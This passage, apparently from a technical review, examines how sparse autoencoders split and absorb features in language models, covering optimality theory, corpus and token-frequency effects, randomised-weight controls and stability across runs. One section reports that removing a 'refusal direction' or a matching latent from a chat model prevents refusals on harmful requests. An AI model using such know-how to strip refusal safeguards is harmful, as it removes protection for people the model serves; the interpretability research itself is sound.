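Dorrell gives a more general account of splitting and absorption. He studies dictionary learning, an idealised version of the SAE problem without an encoder, in which every input gets the best possible activation values. He asks which sets of latents could be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower the loss.

For two latents, his main condition reduces to a short inequality. Let c be the cosine similarity between their directions, and m the average activation of latent 2 over all inputs. Then consider only the inputs on which latent 1 is silent, and let L and H be the lowest and highest activations of latent 2 on those inputs. Provided latent 2 is sometimes silent, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

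L/m ≤ 1 − c ≤ H/m

and the same must hold with the two latents swapped.

Suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". In a true hierarchy, the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does, so L and H are both zero. The inequality then requires c = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. If their directions differ, some small change lowers the loss, such as tilting the labrador latent slightly towards "dog". An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that fires only when another latent with a different direction fires.

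If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", tilting its direction would add some unwanted "dog" to the reconstructions of those inputs. The dog latent couldn't cancel it, because activations can't be negative. For perpendicular latents, c is 0, and the inequality requires the labrador latent to reach at least its average activation on some input where the dog latent is inactive. Rare, independent features easily meet this condition.

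Mutually exclusive categories can also meet it. Perpendicular latents for "mammal" and "fish" are stable, and if every category is absent from at least half of the inputs, the latents are stable at any angle. On Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption are the same phenomenon. Splitting replaces "dog" with a set of mutually exclusive breeds, and absorption does the same except that one member of the set is "dog of no listed breed".

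A latent's direction also depends on which features the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog latent tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. A broad latent in a narrow SAE is therefore unlikely to point exactly along the model's direction for the general concept, if there is one.

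### How far splitting can go

The comparison between 2 and 1.41 is an example of the general rule that a straight line between two points is never longer than a detour. If two latents rebuild a vector together, their activations add up to at least the vector's length, while a single latent pointing in the vector's direction needs an activation equal to that length. So whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a spare latent pointing along the sum of their contributions would lower the penalty.

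Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, this splitting continues until each ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a straight line outwards from the SAE's bias vector, b. Inputs on the same ray differ only in strength, so they can share a latent. Inputs very close to the bias need no latent, because encoding them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

Whether splitting ever stops depends on the number of rays. In the dog example, each breed always appears with the same strengths of p and q, so three rays cover the breeds and a fourth covers "dog". But if the strengths of two features vary independently, each ratio between them is a separate ray, and splitting can continue forever even though the model has only two features.

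But the gains from adding latents shrink quickly. With latents only along the two perpendicular features, the worst-placed vector of length one has a sparsity penalty of 1.41. Adding a latent halfway between them reduces the worst case to 1.08, and two more reduce it to 1.02. An SAE with a limited number of latents can usually reduce its loss more by using them elsewhere. Practical SAEs are also far from the limit, because they have far fewer latents than activation vectors to reconstruct. The limit shows that splitting can continue without an endless supply of concepts, but it doesn't predict how much splitting will occur at a given width.

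Dorrell argues that splitting probably doesn't show that networks lack hierarchies, since the autoencoder's objective breaks up hierarchies even when the network encodes them. A splitting tree doesn't show that the model has a hierarchy either, because coloured shapes and round clouds of points also split, and they have no levels. Finer latents lower the loss with or without a hierarchy, so a split alone does little to show whether the model encodes one.

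### Trained autoencoders and the theoretical optimum

Dorrell notes that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still not be optimal. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with an imperfect hierarchy, for example, the original features satisfy the two-latent inequality, yet the trained SAE absorbed part of the common feature. Dorrell also notes that the conditions apply to the idealised problem, whereas a real SAE has a simple encoder and training may not find the best solution.

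He checked the two-latent condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on text from the SAE's training corpus, but he did find some on text from more distant sources. Passing is only weak evidence that the SAE is close to optimal, because pairs of rarely active latents pass easily.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a result less favourable to the theory. He generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight present at a time, and varied how many of them were nested in parent–child pairs. He then trained 200 SAEs across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width. Theory predicts that the best solution merges nested features, at least when there are only two features. None of the 200 SAEs did this, and none recovered all 256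 features.

The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents mostly didn't match individual features. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match. The share of latents active was also 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Training for twice as long at one setting barely changed these results, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with the more usual small batches also produced no recoveries or merges. The degree of nesting had little effect. Doubling the width helped most, but it raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

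Plascencia used a basic SAE without the additions that later designs use to improve sparsity, and his data had more features active at once than many toy experiments, so his result doesn't mean that SAEs for language models consist of meaningless mixtures. But it does mean we can't predict what a trained SAE will contain by reasoning about the best possible solution. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured in Gemma is direct evidence that the predicted distortion happens in practice.

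Results are more encouraging on simpler data. Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered independent features when it had exactly as many latents as there were features and few features were present at once. Dorrell cites two other studies that prove recovery when features are sparse enough, one of which also requires that no two feature directions point partly the same way. But nested features aren't independent, and categories that share a parent component have directions that point partly the same way. Researchers also don't know how many features a language model has, so they can't give the SAE the same number of latents.

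## Do token frequencies and the autoencoder's corpus decide what splits?

An SAE can lower its loss by splitting almost any latent, but it has a limited number of latents. Each additional latent tends to go where it lowers the loss most. Because the loss is averaged over the tokens in the SAE corpus, a group that appears often in that corpus affects the loss more than a rare one.

### The gain from one split

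Suppose one latent covers a group of tokens that makes up a share p of the corpus. The latent has a single direction, so it misses some of the differences among the group's members. Let V be the part of that squared error, averaged over the group, that a second latent would remove. Splitting the group then lowers the average error by about

gain = p × V

If one group appears on 10% of tokens with V equal to 0.1, and another appears on 0.1% of tokens with V equal to 1, splitting the first gains 0.01 and splitting the second gains 0.001. The first group splits at a smaller width, although the model separates the members of the second more widely. If a different corpus swapped the two frequencies, the gains would be 0.0001 and 0.1, and the second group would split first even though the model was the same. An early split is therefore poor evidence that the model treats that distinction as more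 basic than a later one.

Splitting can also reduce the sparsity penalty, and frequency multiplies that reduction too. A fuller formula is p × (V + λS), where S is the fall in total activation. In the labrador example, V was 0 and S was 0.59. A common breed would get its own latent before a rare one even if the model represented both the same way.

Each further split of the same group usually gains less. Suppose the day of the year traces a circle of radius one on 10% of tokens, and n latents each cover an equal arc, one at a time. Ignoring the penalty, the average error is about

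0.1 × π²/(3n²)

The eleventh latent lowers this error by about 0.0006, as much as a new latent would for a feature of length one that is active on 0.06% of tokens and that the SAE had missed entirely. The 101st lowers it only as much as a latent for such a feature active on one token in 1.5 million. As the SAE widens, latents could therefore keep going to a common continuous quantity instead of to rare features, but more and more slowly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes this tiling. Real dictionaries may stop adding latents for the quantity sooner, as Gurnee and colleagues' did for character counts. Two neighbouring latents that are active together can reconstruct the points between them, which leaves less error for a new latent to remove.

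The formula treats each group as if the rest of the SAE stayed fixed. But other latents may already capture the difference between two members of a group, and adding a latent changes the best directions for its neighbours. Rare groups also provide few examples to learn from. A group that occurs on one token in a billion would have appeared about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used.

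The frequency explanation also omits a larger factor, which is how many latents the SAE may use at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how well the best single latent in each of several SAEs, with 512 to about 131,000 latents, identifies words that begin with "a". The score fell as the SAEs widened, as it would if the general latent were splitting, then rose again at the largest widths. When the researchers matched the sparsity of the narrower SAEs to that of the widest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. If so, frequency may help determine which groups split first, but whether some groups split at all depends on the sparsity setting.

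### Which concepts get their own latents

Templeton and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose 100 to 200 of each whose names are single words with few other meanings. To decide whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they ran the concept's name through the model and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

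Elements that often appear in the text almost always had a latent, and those that rarely appear did not. The wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, this is just under one token in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

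The simple account predicts a pattern like this if concepts differ much more in frequency than in the error a new latent would remove. An SAE with N live latents would then use them for roughly the N most common concepts. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is linked to Zipf's law, by which the Nth most common item in a collection is about 1/N as frequent as the most common one. The cut-off frequency would then fall in proportion to 1/N, as it did.

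As the London boroughs showed, a missing latent didn't mean that Claude lacked the concept. Frequency affected which concepts the SAE displayed, and it may also have affected how Claude represented them. The SAE's training corpus was very similar to Claude's pretraining text, so a concept that was common in one was common in the other. The SAE may have had more chances to learn such a concept, or Claude may have represented it more distinctly in the first place. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

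In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted short runs of tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found many that were over a million times more common than an arbitrary run of the same length. They also found that GPT-2 Small's activations depend heavily on the last few tokens. When they gave the model only the last three, the activation vector was usually close to the one for the whole text. An SAE can therefore remove much of its error by learning the most common tokens and pairs.

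Token frequency seems to have shaped a widely used set of public SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The most common tokens had their own latents, while less common tokens with similar meanings shared one. When the researchers ran each token through the model alone, latents in wider SAEs responded strongly to fewer different tokens. Features split here because a wider SAE has room to replace a shared latent with latents for particular words.

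Dooms and Wilhelm then added a table to the SAE with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to every reconstruction, so the latents need to reconstruct only what the context changes. Fewer than 5% of the latents in these SAEs responded to any lone token, compared with 76% in a public SAE for the same layer, although the SAEs also differed in other ways. In a small blind comparison of 20 latents per SAE, adding the table to one design raised the average complexity score from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning).

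The result suggests that many token-level branches would disappear from a splitting tree if the SAE could store tokens using fewer latents, even if the model stayed the same. Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that the latents in these branches reflect the statistics of the training tokens more than interesting behaviour in the model. But a language model does represent which token it has just read, because it needs that information to predict the next one. Token frequency explains why the SAE uses so many latents for this information, but not how the information got into the activations.

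Frequency alone wrongly predicts that an SAE will have more latents specific to the languages most common in its corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports on SAEs whose corpus was 74% English, with the rest labelled German, Spanish, French or Italian. Each of these five languages had fewer latents specific to it than the other languages in the study. One possible reason is that a latent for English would fire on most of the corpus, so the SAE's bias vector can largely replace it. The SAE may also divide common languages by subject, using latents that several languages share. Text in an unfamiliar language might differ from other text mainly in its language, which would make a latent for that language useful. This explanation is untested, but it shows why V matters in the formula as well as p.

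### The same model with different text

Changing the SAE's training corpus while keeping the model fixed can separate the effect of that corpus from the effect of the pretraining text. A new corpus might change the tree by bringing out different distinctions that the model already makes. For example, concert reviews might bring out the distinction between violins and harps. The new corpus might also create a grouping that the model doesn't have.

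Suppose a model represents "violin" and "orchestra" by two perpendicular directions of length one, v and o, but the two always occur together in the SAE corpus. One "orchestral violin" latent along v + o reconstructs every example. The latent combines two directions that the model represents separately because they always occur together in the corpus. On a text about folk fiddlers, where only v is present, it reconstructs (v + o)/2, which loses half of the squared length and adds an "orchestra" component absent from the model's representation.

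Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found a clear case of selection. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, with the same settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. One corpus was the Pile, and the other was LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They put both into the model's chat format. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

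| SAE corpus | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |

The researchers also tested both SAEs on a target that didn't depend on either, the "refusal direction" found in earlier work. This direction is the average difference between a chat model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse. One latent from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

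The best-matching latents also had different meanings. The chat SAE's latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's latent fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to represent references to harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so the SAE would have benefited little from a latent for them. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat latent's direction from the model prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

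The model distinguished harmful requests whichever SAE the researchers used, so the chat corpus didn't create the distinction. The two latents resemble a broad parent and a narrower child, but both SAEs had the same width, so the difference came from the corpus. Kissane and colleagues think a much wider Pile SAE might also find the narrower latent. They cite a report from Anthropic's researchers that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE corpus produced more latents on that subject, which again suggests that a corpus can expand part of a hierarchy without any change to the model.

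They also trained SAEs on the base model, Qwen before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this task, the SAE's training text mattered more than which of the two closely related models it was trained on. But the study covers one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model and corpus.

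Results from a single run are hard to interpret because SAE training is partly random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents twice, changing only the random starting weights, and only 30% of the latents in one run had a match in the other. SAEs trained on different corpora have to differ by more than this before the corpus can explain the difference. The gap on the refusal direction is large and fits the frequency account, but a count of latents that differ between two corpora would be weak evidence of a corpus effect without repeated runs.

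### Text written by the model itself

One way to avoid an unsuitable corpus is to train the SAE on text generated by the model itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only a start-of-text marker to generate about 100 million tokens or more. They argue that outside text may go beyond what a model has learned, so an SAE trained on it may pick up patterns that don't belong to the model.

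One study compared corpora by training two SAEs on each, with different random starts, and counting how many latents in the two SAEs matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% matched when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been trained on. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, 71% matched with its own generated text and with two of the three instruction collections, and 61% with the third. Across five models, two collections of ordinary web text gave at least as many matching latents as the model's own text. The Pile always gave more, and the other collection gave more for every model except GPT-2 Small.

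Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", their term for latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of seven models, autoencoders trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features than those trained on web text. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were pretrained on the Pile itself. This is weak evidence that web text creates false distinctions, because a latent that fires on random text may still respond to something real, such as unusual tokens or the lack of grammar.

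Self-generated text also doesn't remove the influence of frequency. A model trained to imitate its pretraining text will tend to write about common subjects often and rare ones seldom. In this case, the text also favours common openings because every sample begins from the same marker, and less than a quarter of the vocabulary ever appeared as a first token. Each model's SAEs had only one width, so the study can't show whether self-generated text changes how latents split.

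### When parents and children change with the text

Researchers can also keep the SAE fixed and change only the text they test it on. Dorrell did this when he checked his two-latent condition on GPT-2 Small. Pairs of latents violated the condition on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code, but none did on English Wikipedia or on OpenWebText, the SAE's training corpus. The violating pairs tended to be hierarchical, with one latent firing only when the other did.

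One latent responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fires widely, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fires, so the grammatical latent becomes its child even though the model and the SAE haven't changed. Code provides a similar example. A latent that marks stray spaces in prose fires on indentation in code. Another latent responds to islands and beaches in ordinary web text but fires on nested indentation in code, and whenever it does, the stray-space latent is also active.

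Islands are not a kind of stray space. The example matters for splitting trees because some methods, including the one behind Bricken and colleagues' mathematics graph, link latents by how much they fire on the same tokens. The links can therefore depend on the text used to draw the tree as well as the text used to train the SAE. A link that holds on several unrelated kinds of text is better evidence of a relation in the model.

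Dorrell's test doesn't show what an SAE trained on French or code would learn. His theory predicts that retraining would break up these pairs, for example by giving the grammatical latent some of the loan-word latent's role. The SAE fits code poorly, so its latents suit one corpus better than another, but this could happen whether the corpus selected the latents or created them.

### Families in scientific abstracts

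Training SAEs on narrow corpora shows individual feature families in more detail. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and, separately, of 153,000 machine learning abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that an OpenAI model produces to summarise a whole text, so these SAEs weren't trained on token-by-token activations.

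The researchers followed latents through SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, linking each latent to the one most similar in direction in a narrower SAE. Three astrophysics families turned out differently:

| Subject | What happened in wider SAEs |
|---|---|
| Periodicity | A general latent remained, and narrower ones appeared, such as one for repeating signals from blazars (a kind of active galaxy) |
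| O-type stars | One nearly identical latent appeared in every SAE, with no split |
| Luminous blue variables | The latent remained, and the widest SAE added latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies |

The first family looks like a real division of a subject. On the frequency account, O-type stars may fail to split because too few abstracts discuss them, or because those abstracts are too alike. The third family isn't a useful grouping. Luminous blue variables are stars, while the other two latents concern a model of the universe and a type of distant galaxy. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the link may come from the abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG. Their method also helped produce this grouping, because there is always a nearest match in the narrower SAE, even when it isn't close.

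They checked the links by going from the narrowest SAE to the widest both directly and through the middle one. In a tidy tree, both routes would lead to the same latents. The routes agreed perfectly almost exclusively in groups of three latents or fewer, and in other groups the overlap was generally between 0 and 0.6. Larger branches therefore depended heavily on which SAEs they compared.

The three SAEs differed in sparsity as well as width, using 16, 32 and 64 latents per abstract. When SAEs of all three widths used 16, more than a third of the latents in the narrowest one (over 1,100) recurred almost unchanged in both wider ones. That number dropped sharply when the SAEs could use more latents at once. As with the words beginning with "a", sparsity may partly explain what looks like an effect of width.

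O'Neill and colleagues also built trees within a single SAE, linking latents that often fire on the same abstracts. In each linked pair, the latent that fires more often is the parent, so which one is the parent depends on the corpus. In a collection of papers on machine translation, a latent for translation could fire more often than one for neural networks and become its parent. Depending on the SAE, between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict when the family would be active.

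Both corpora were embedded with the same model, so their SAEs can be compared directly. Most latents in the astrophysics SAE had no close match in the machine learning SAE. The main exception was a family about machine learning, a subject that appears in both fields. Its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 to their best matches, ranging from 0.39 for "deep learning" to 0.90 for "automation". Predictions of when these astrophysics latents would fire were only slightly worse when based on the descriptions of their matches. This is what we would expect if the corpus selects which of the model's distinctions an SAE finds, since the two SAEs found similar distinctions where their subjects overlap.

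Ten of the matched pairs of latents had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.95, but little in common in meaning. In one pair, one latent responded to substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the other to subgraphs, which are parts of mathematical networks. The embedding model may represent a general idea of parts within a whole, or it may respond to the shared prefix "sub". Researchers who saw only one corpus would give the direction too specific a name, so the corpus can create the apparent category even when the direction comes from the model.

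O'Neill and colleagues had SAEs of several widths for each corpus, but they compared latents between corpora at one width at a time. None of these studies compared whole splitting trees across corpora. Such a comparison would require several widths and several random starts for each corpus, the same sparsity throughout, and a common set of texts for drawing the links. The matching family about machine learning shows that some related latents can reappear when the corpus changes, but not that they would split in the same order or along the same lines.

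## Do the same families appear in untrained networks and repeated runs?

Changing the SAE corpus tests how much a tree depends on the text. Randomising the model's weights removes everything the network learned while keeping the text and architecture the same. If an SAE trained on the randomised network's activations produces the same families, training the language model can't have created them.

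If the families disappear, the learned weights were necessary, though the structure could still come from the pretraining text. The table compares this control with another common test, which looks for the same families in a second model trained on the same text:

| Possible source of a tree | With random weights | In a second model trained on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchy the model uses | Disappears | Probably reappears |
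| Statistics of the pretraining text | Disappears | Probably reappears |
| The SAE corpus | Partly survives | Reappears if the SAE corpus is the same |
| The SAE objective | Partly survives | Reappears |

A random network gives each token its own random vector, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular. "Violin" is then no closer to "cello" than to "carburettor", so a family of instruments can't come from the token vectors.

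Context is different, because later layers mix in the vectors of earlier tokens. Suppose a layer simply averages the vectors of the n different words before each position. If two passages share a fraction s of their words, the cosine similarity between their averages is about

(s × n/n²) / (1/√n × 1/√n) = s

Physics papers share more words with each other than with recipes, so their activations would be more alike even in an untrained network. An SAE trained on these activations could plausibly learn a family of latents for subjects and sub-subjects.

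### Shuffled weights in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran this control on their one-layer transformer by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Every matrix kept the same numbers, so any difference in the results had to come from how training had arranged them.

The SAE for the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents fired in recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but on a seemingly arbitrary selection of examples, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

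The conclusion seems right for individual latents, although it rests on the researchers' own interpretation of them, which they published for others to check. It is less informative about families because they didn't report how the shuffled model's latents split at different widths.

### Similar scores in larger models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each trained model with four altered versions. An embedding here is the vector the model first uses to represent a token.

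| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Replaced all the weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained embedding and unembedding vectors |
| Step 0 | Used the model's original weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

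The SAEs had 64 latents for each dimension of the model's residual stream and used 32 at a time. The researchers trained them on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection, and found similar results in a smaller set of experiments with a billion tokens.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. The same model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens.

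In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. The control scored close to chance, so the test did not give everything a high score. Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

These scores measure how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires, and "fires on the word 'span'" can be a perfect explanation. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the examples that activated a latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens:

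H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one token, p₂ the share on another, and so on. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise. The trained models' later latents therefore respond to more varied tokens while remaining about as easy to explain. High entropy alone would not distinguish them from the control's latents, which also had high entropy but were mostly inexplicable.

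Entropy still doesn't show whether latents form families. A latent for "the" in physics and a latent for "the" anywhere both have an entropy of 0, so entropy doesn't detect the splits by context that Anthropic found striking. A randomised model could have many such splits and still have low entropy.

### How the two controls fit together

Both studies found that random networks produce many latents for single tokens. Anthropic's researchers judged the remaining latents to be much worse than the trained model's. In Heap and colleagues' study, average scores often hid any such difference.

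Model size accounts for part of the disagreement. Heap and colleagues found that randomised versions of small models, such as Pythia-70M, also scored relatively poorly, and that the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed in larger models. They connect this to Anthropic's result, which came from a one-layer model.

But Heap and colleagues' larger models also had wider SAEs, because the number of latents grew with the number of dimensions. The SAE for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, while the one for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000, enough for several per token. A wider SAE may have more room for narrow latents that are easy to explain. However, the researchers found similar results on Pythia-160M when they varied the width eightfold. The studies also used different activations. Anthropic took its activations from the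 MLP block, while Heap and colleagues took theirs from the residual stream, which carries the token's own vector forward and so makes single-token latents easier to learn.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network might suit an SAE. It may preserve sparse structure already present in its input, or it may create some of its own. The first follows from simple algebra. If W is a random matrix and a token's vector is the sum of a parent component g and an increment q, then

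W(g + q) = Wg + Wq

The output is still a parent plus an increment, and a large random matrix also roughly preserves the angles between vectors. For the second, they passed word vectors through an untrained two-layer network and found that an SAE could then describe them more sparsely. The same happened with random noise, so the architecture can make activations look sparser even when the input doesn't come from language.

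One version of the untrained network randomises the layers but keeps the trained embeddings. If those embeddings already place "violin" near "cello", the random layers could preserve that similarity, and an SAE might find the family deep in the network even though the model learned it in training. Only the versions that also randomise the embeddings, or use the weights from before training, rule this out.

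SAEs can also score well when part of the SAE, rather than the model, is randomised, which is another reason not to rely on the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of their components at or near random values. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed and learned only when each latent should fire. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 across these versions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and similarly small gaps on several other tests.

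The SAE with fixed random directions has no families like those in Anthropic's maps, because random directions are nearly perpendicular, yet its latents remained easy to explain. A high interpretability score for the latents in a tree is therefore very weak evidence that the links between them are meaningful.

### Comparing the arrangement of latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared how latents are arranged relative to one another, which bears more directly on the question of families. They paired latents across two SAEs by finding those with the most strongly correlated activations on the same text. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on things like punctuation and pairs with no top tokens in common, then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in two ways.

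One measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every pair of latents in each SAE and checks whether the two SAEs rank those distances similarly. The other, SVCCA, searches for combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that correlate. SVCCA is less strict because it can stretch one space to fit the other.

Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version in which they had randomised all the weights except the embeddings. Both similarity scores were very low, even for the same layer. They take this as evidence that the similarities they found between trained models reflect learned computation and not just sparse text.

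That is the most direct evidence so far that random weights destroy the arrangement of latents, but it is limited. Only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. In other comparisons using the researchers' own SAEs, only 2% to 4% passed, which the researchers attribute to short training. Two SAEs trained on the same trained model from different random starts had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for matching layers, so scores can be low even without a random model in the comparison. Pythia-70M is also the size at which Heap and colleagues found trained and random models easiest to distinguish.

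Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents on one subject, which they picked out by keywords. This table compares the middle layers of two trained Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters:

| Subject | Pairs of latents | SVCCA score | Score with pairs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
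| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Shuffling keeps the same latents but pairs them at random, so the high scores mean that each group's members are arranged similarly in both models. Most groups also passed this test in a comparison of two Gemma models, but countries didn't (0.39 against 0.17, p = 0.07).

The whole-space results suggest some caution about families. For one pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 but the RSA score was only 0.195. Both were far above chance, but agreement was much weaker on RSA, which compares how close latents are to each other, and splitting trees depend on that closeness. Lan and colleagues didn't test feature splitting, and their keyword groups aren't divided into parent and child features.

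### Agreement between trained models

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second one-layer transformer with the same architecture and text but a different random start, then trained an SAE on it. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. The correlation was 0.85 for the base64 letter latent and 0.92 for a Hebrew latent.

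The comparison with neurons somewhat favors the latents, since each latent was matched to the best of 4,096 candidates and each neuron to the best of only 512. Still, rare latents seldom correlate strongly by chance, and the individual examples are convincing. For latents with poor matches, Bricken and colleagues suggest that the two models may have learned different features, or that the two SAEs may have split the same features differently.

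This kind of agreement can't show whether a latent reflects the model or its training data. Both transformers learned from the Pile, and both SAEs had the same design. If the Pile's statistics shaped the models, they would shape both in the same way, and any bias in the SAE's objective would affect both SAEs. Agreement makes it unlikely that a latent is an accident of one model's starting weights, but it doesn't rule out any explanation in the first table. Bricken and colleagues call it the "most minimal version of universality", and argue for a broader version by pointing to similar features in earlier work on other models.

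Models with different training histories provide a better test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs with 131,072 latents for two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 11,000 latents had a counterpart whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or more. Some matches are quite specific, such as those for trade tariffs and milkvetch plants. But the two SAEs used the same texts, and the companies' training data probably overlap, so shared text could explain these matches too.

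### Repeated SAEs on one model

Differences between two SAEs trained on the same model can't come from the model. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier is from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which reports it for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the two latents' encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too.

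SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M from different random starts shared 42% of their latents. Across nine random starts, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An interpretable branch of a tree may therefore be missing when someone repeats the training.

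Overlap fell as the SAEs got wider, which is a problem for splitting trees because their finest branches come from the widest SAEs. It also fell when more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep only the k largest activations. Anthropic's early SAEs used the penalty, so the 30% figure may overstate how unstable their families were.

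Overlap between SAEs of different widths can be much higher. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 70% of the directions in embedding-model SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Many broad latents in those models therefore remain in wider SAEs instead of splitting. Families can also lose their shared direction as SAEs widen. Among latents for two-letter and one-letter word beginnings, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in the widest. The widest SAE could also use twice as many latents at a time, so width may not be the only cause.

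### A stable parent with unstable children

Low overlap between runs doesn't mean that the family as a whole is unstable. Suppose a model represents eight equally common instruments by these vectors:

a₁ = (1, 1.41, 0, 0, 0)
a₂ = (1, 0, 1.41, 0, 0)
a₃ = (1, 0, 0, 1.41, 0)
a₄ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1.41)
b₁ = (1, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71)
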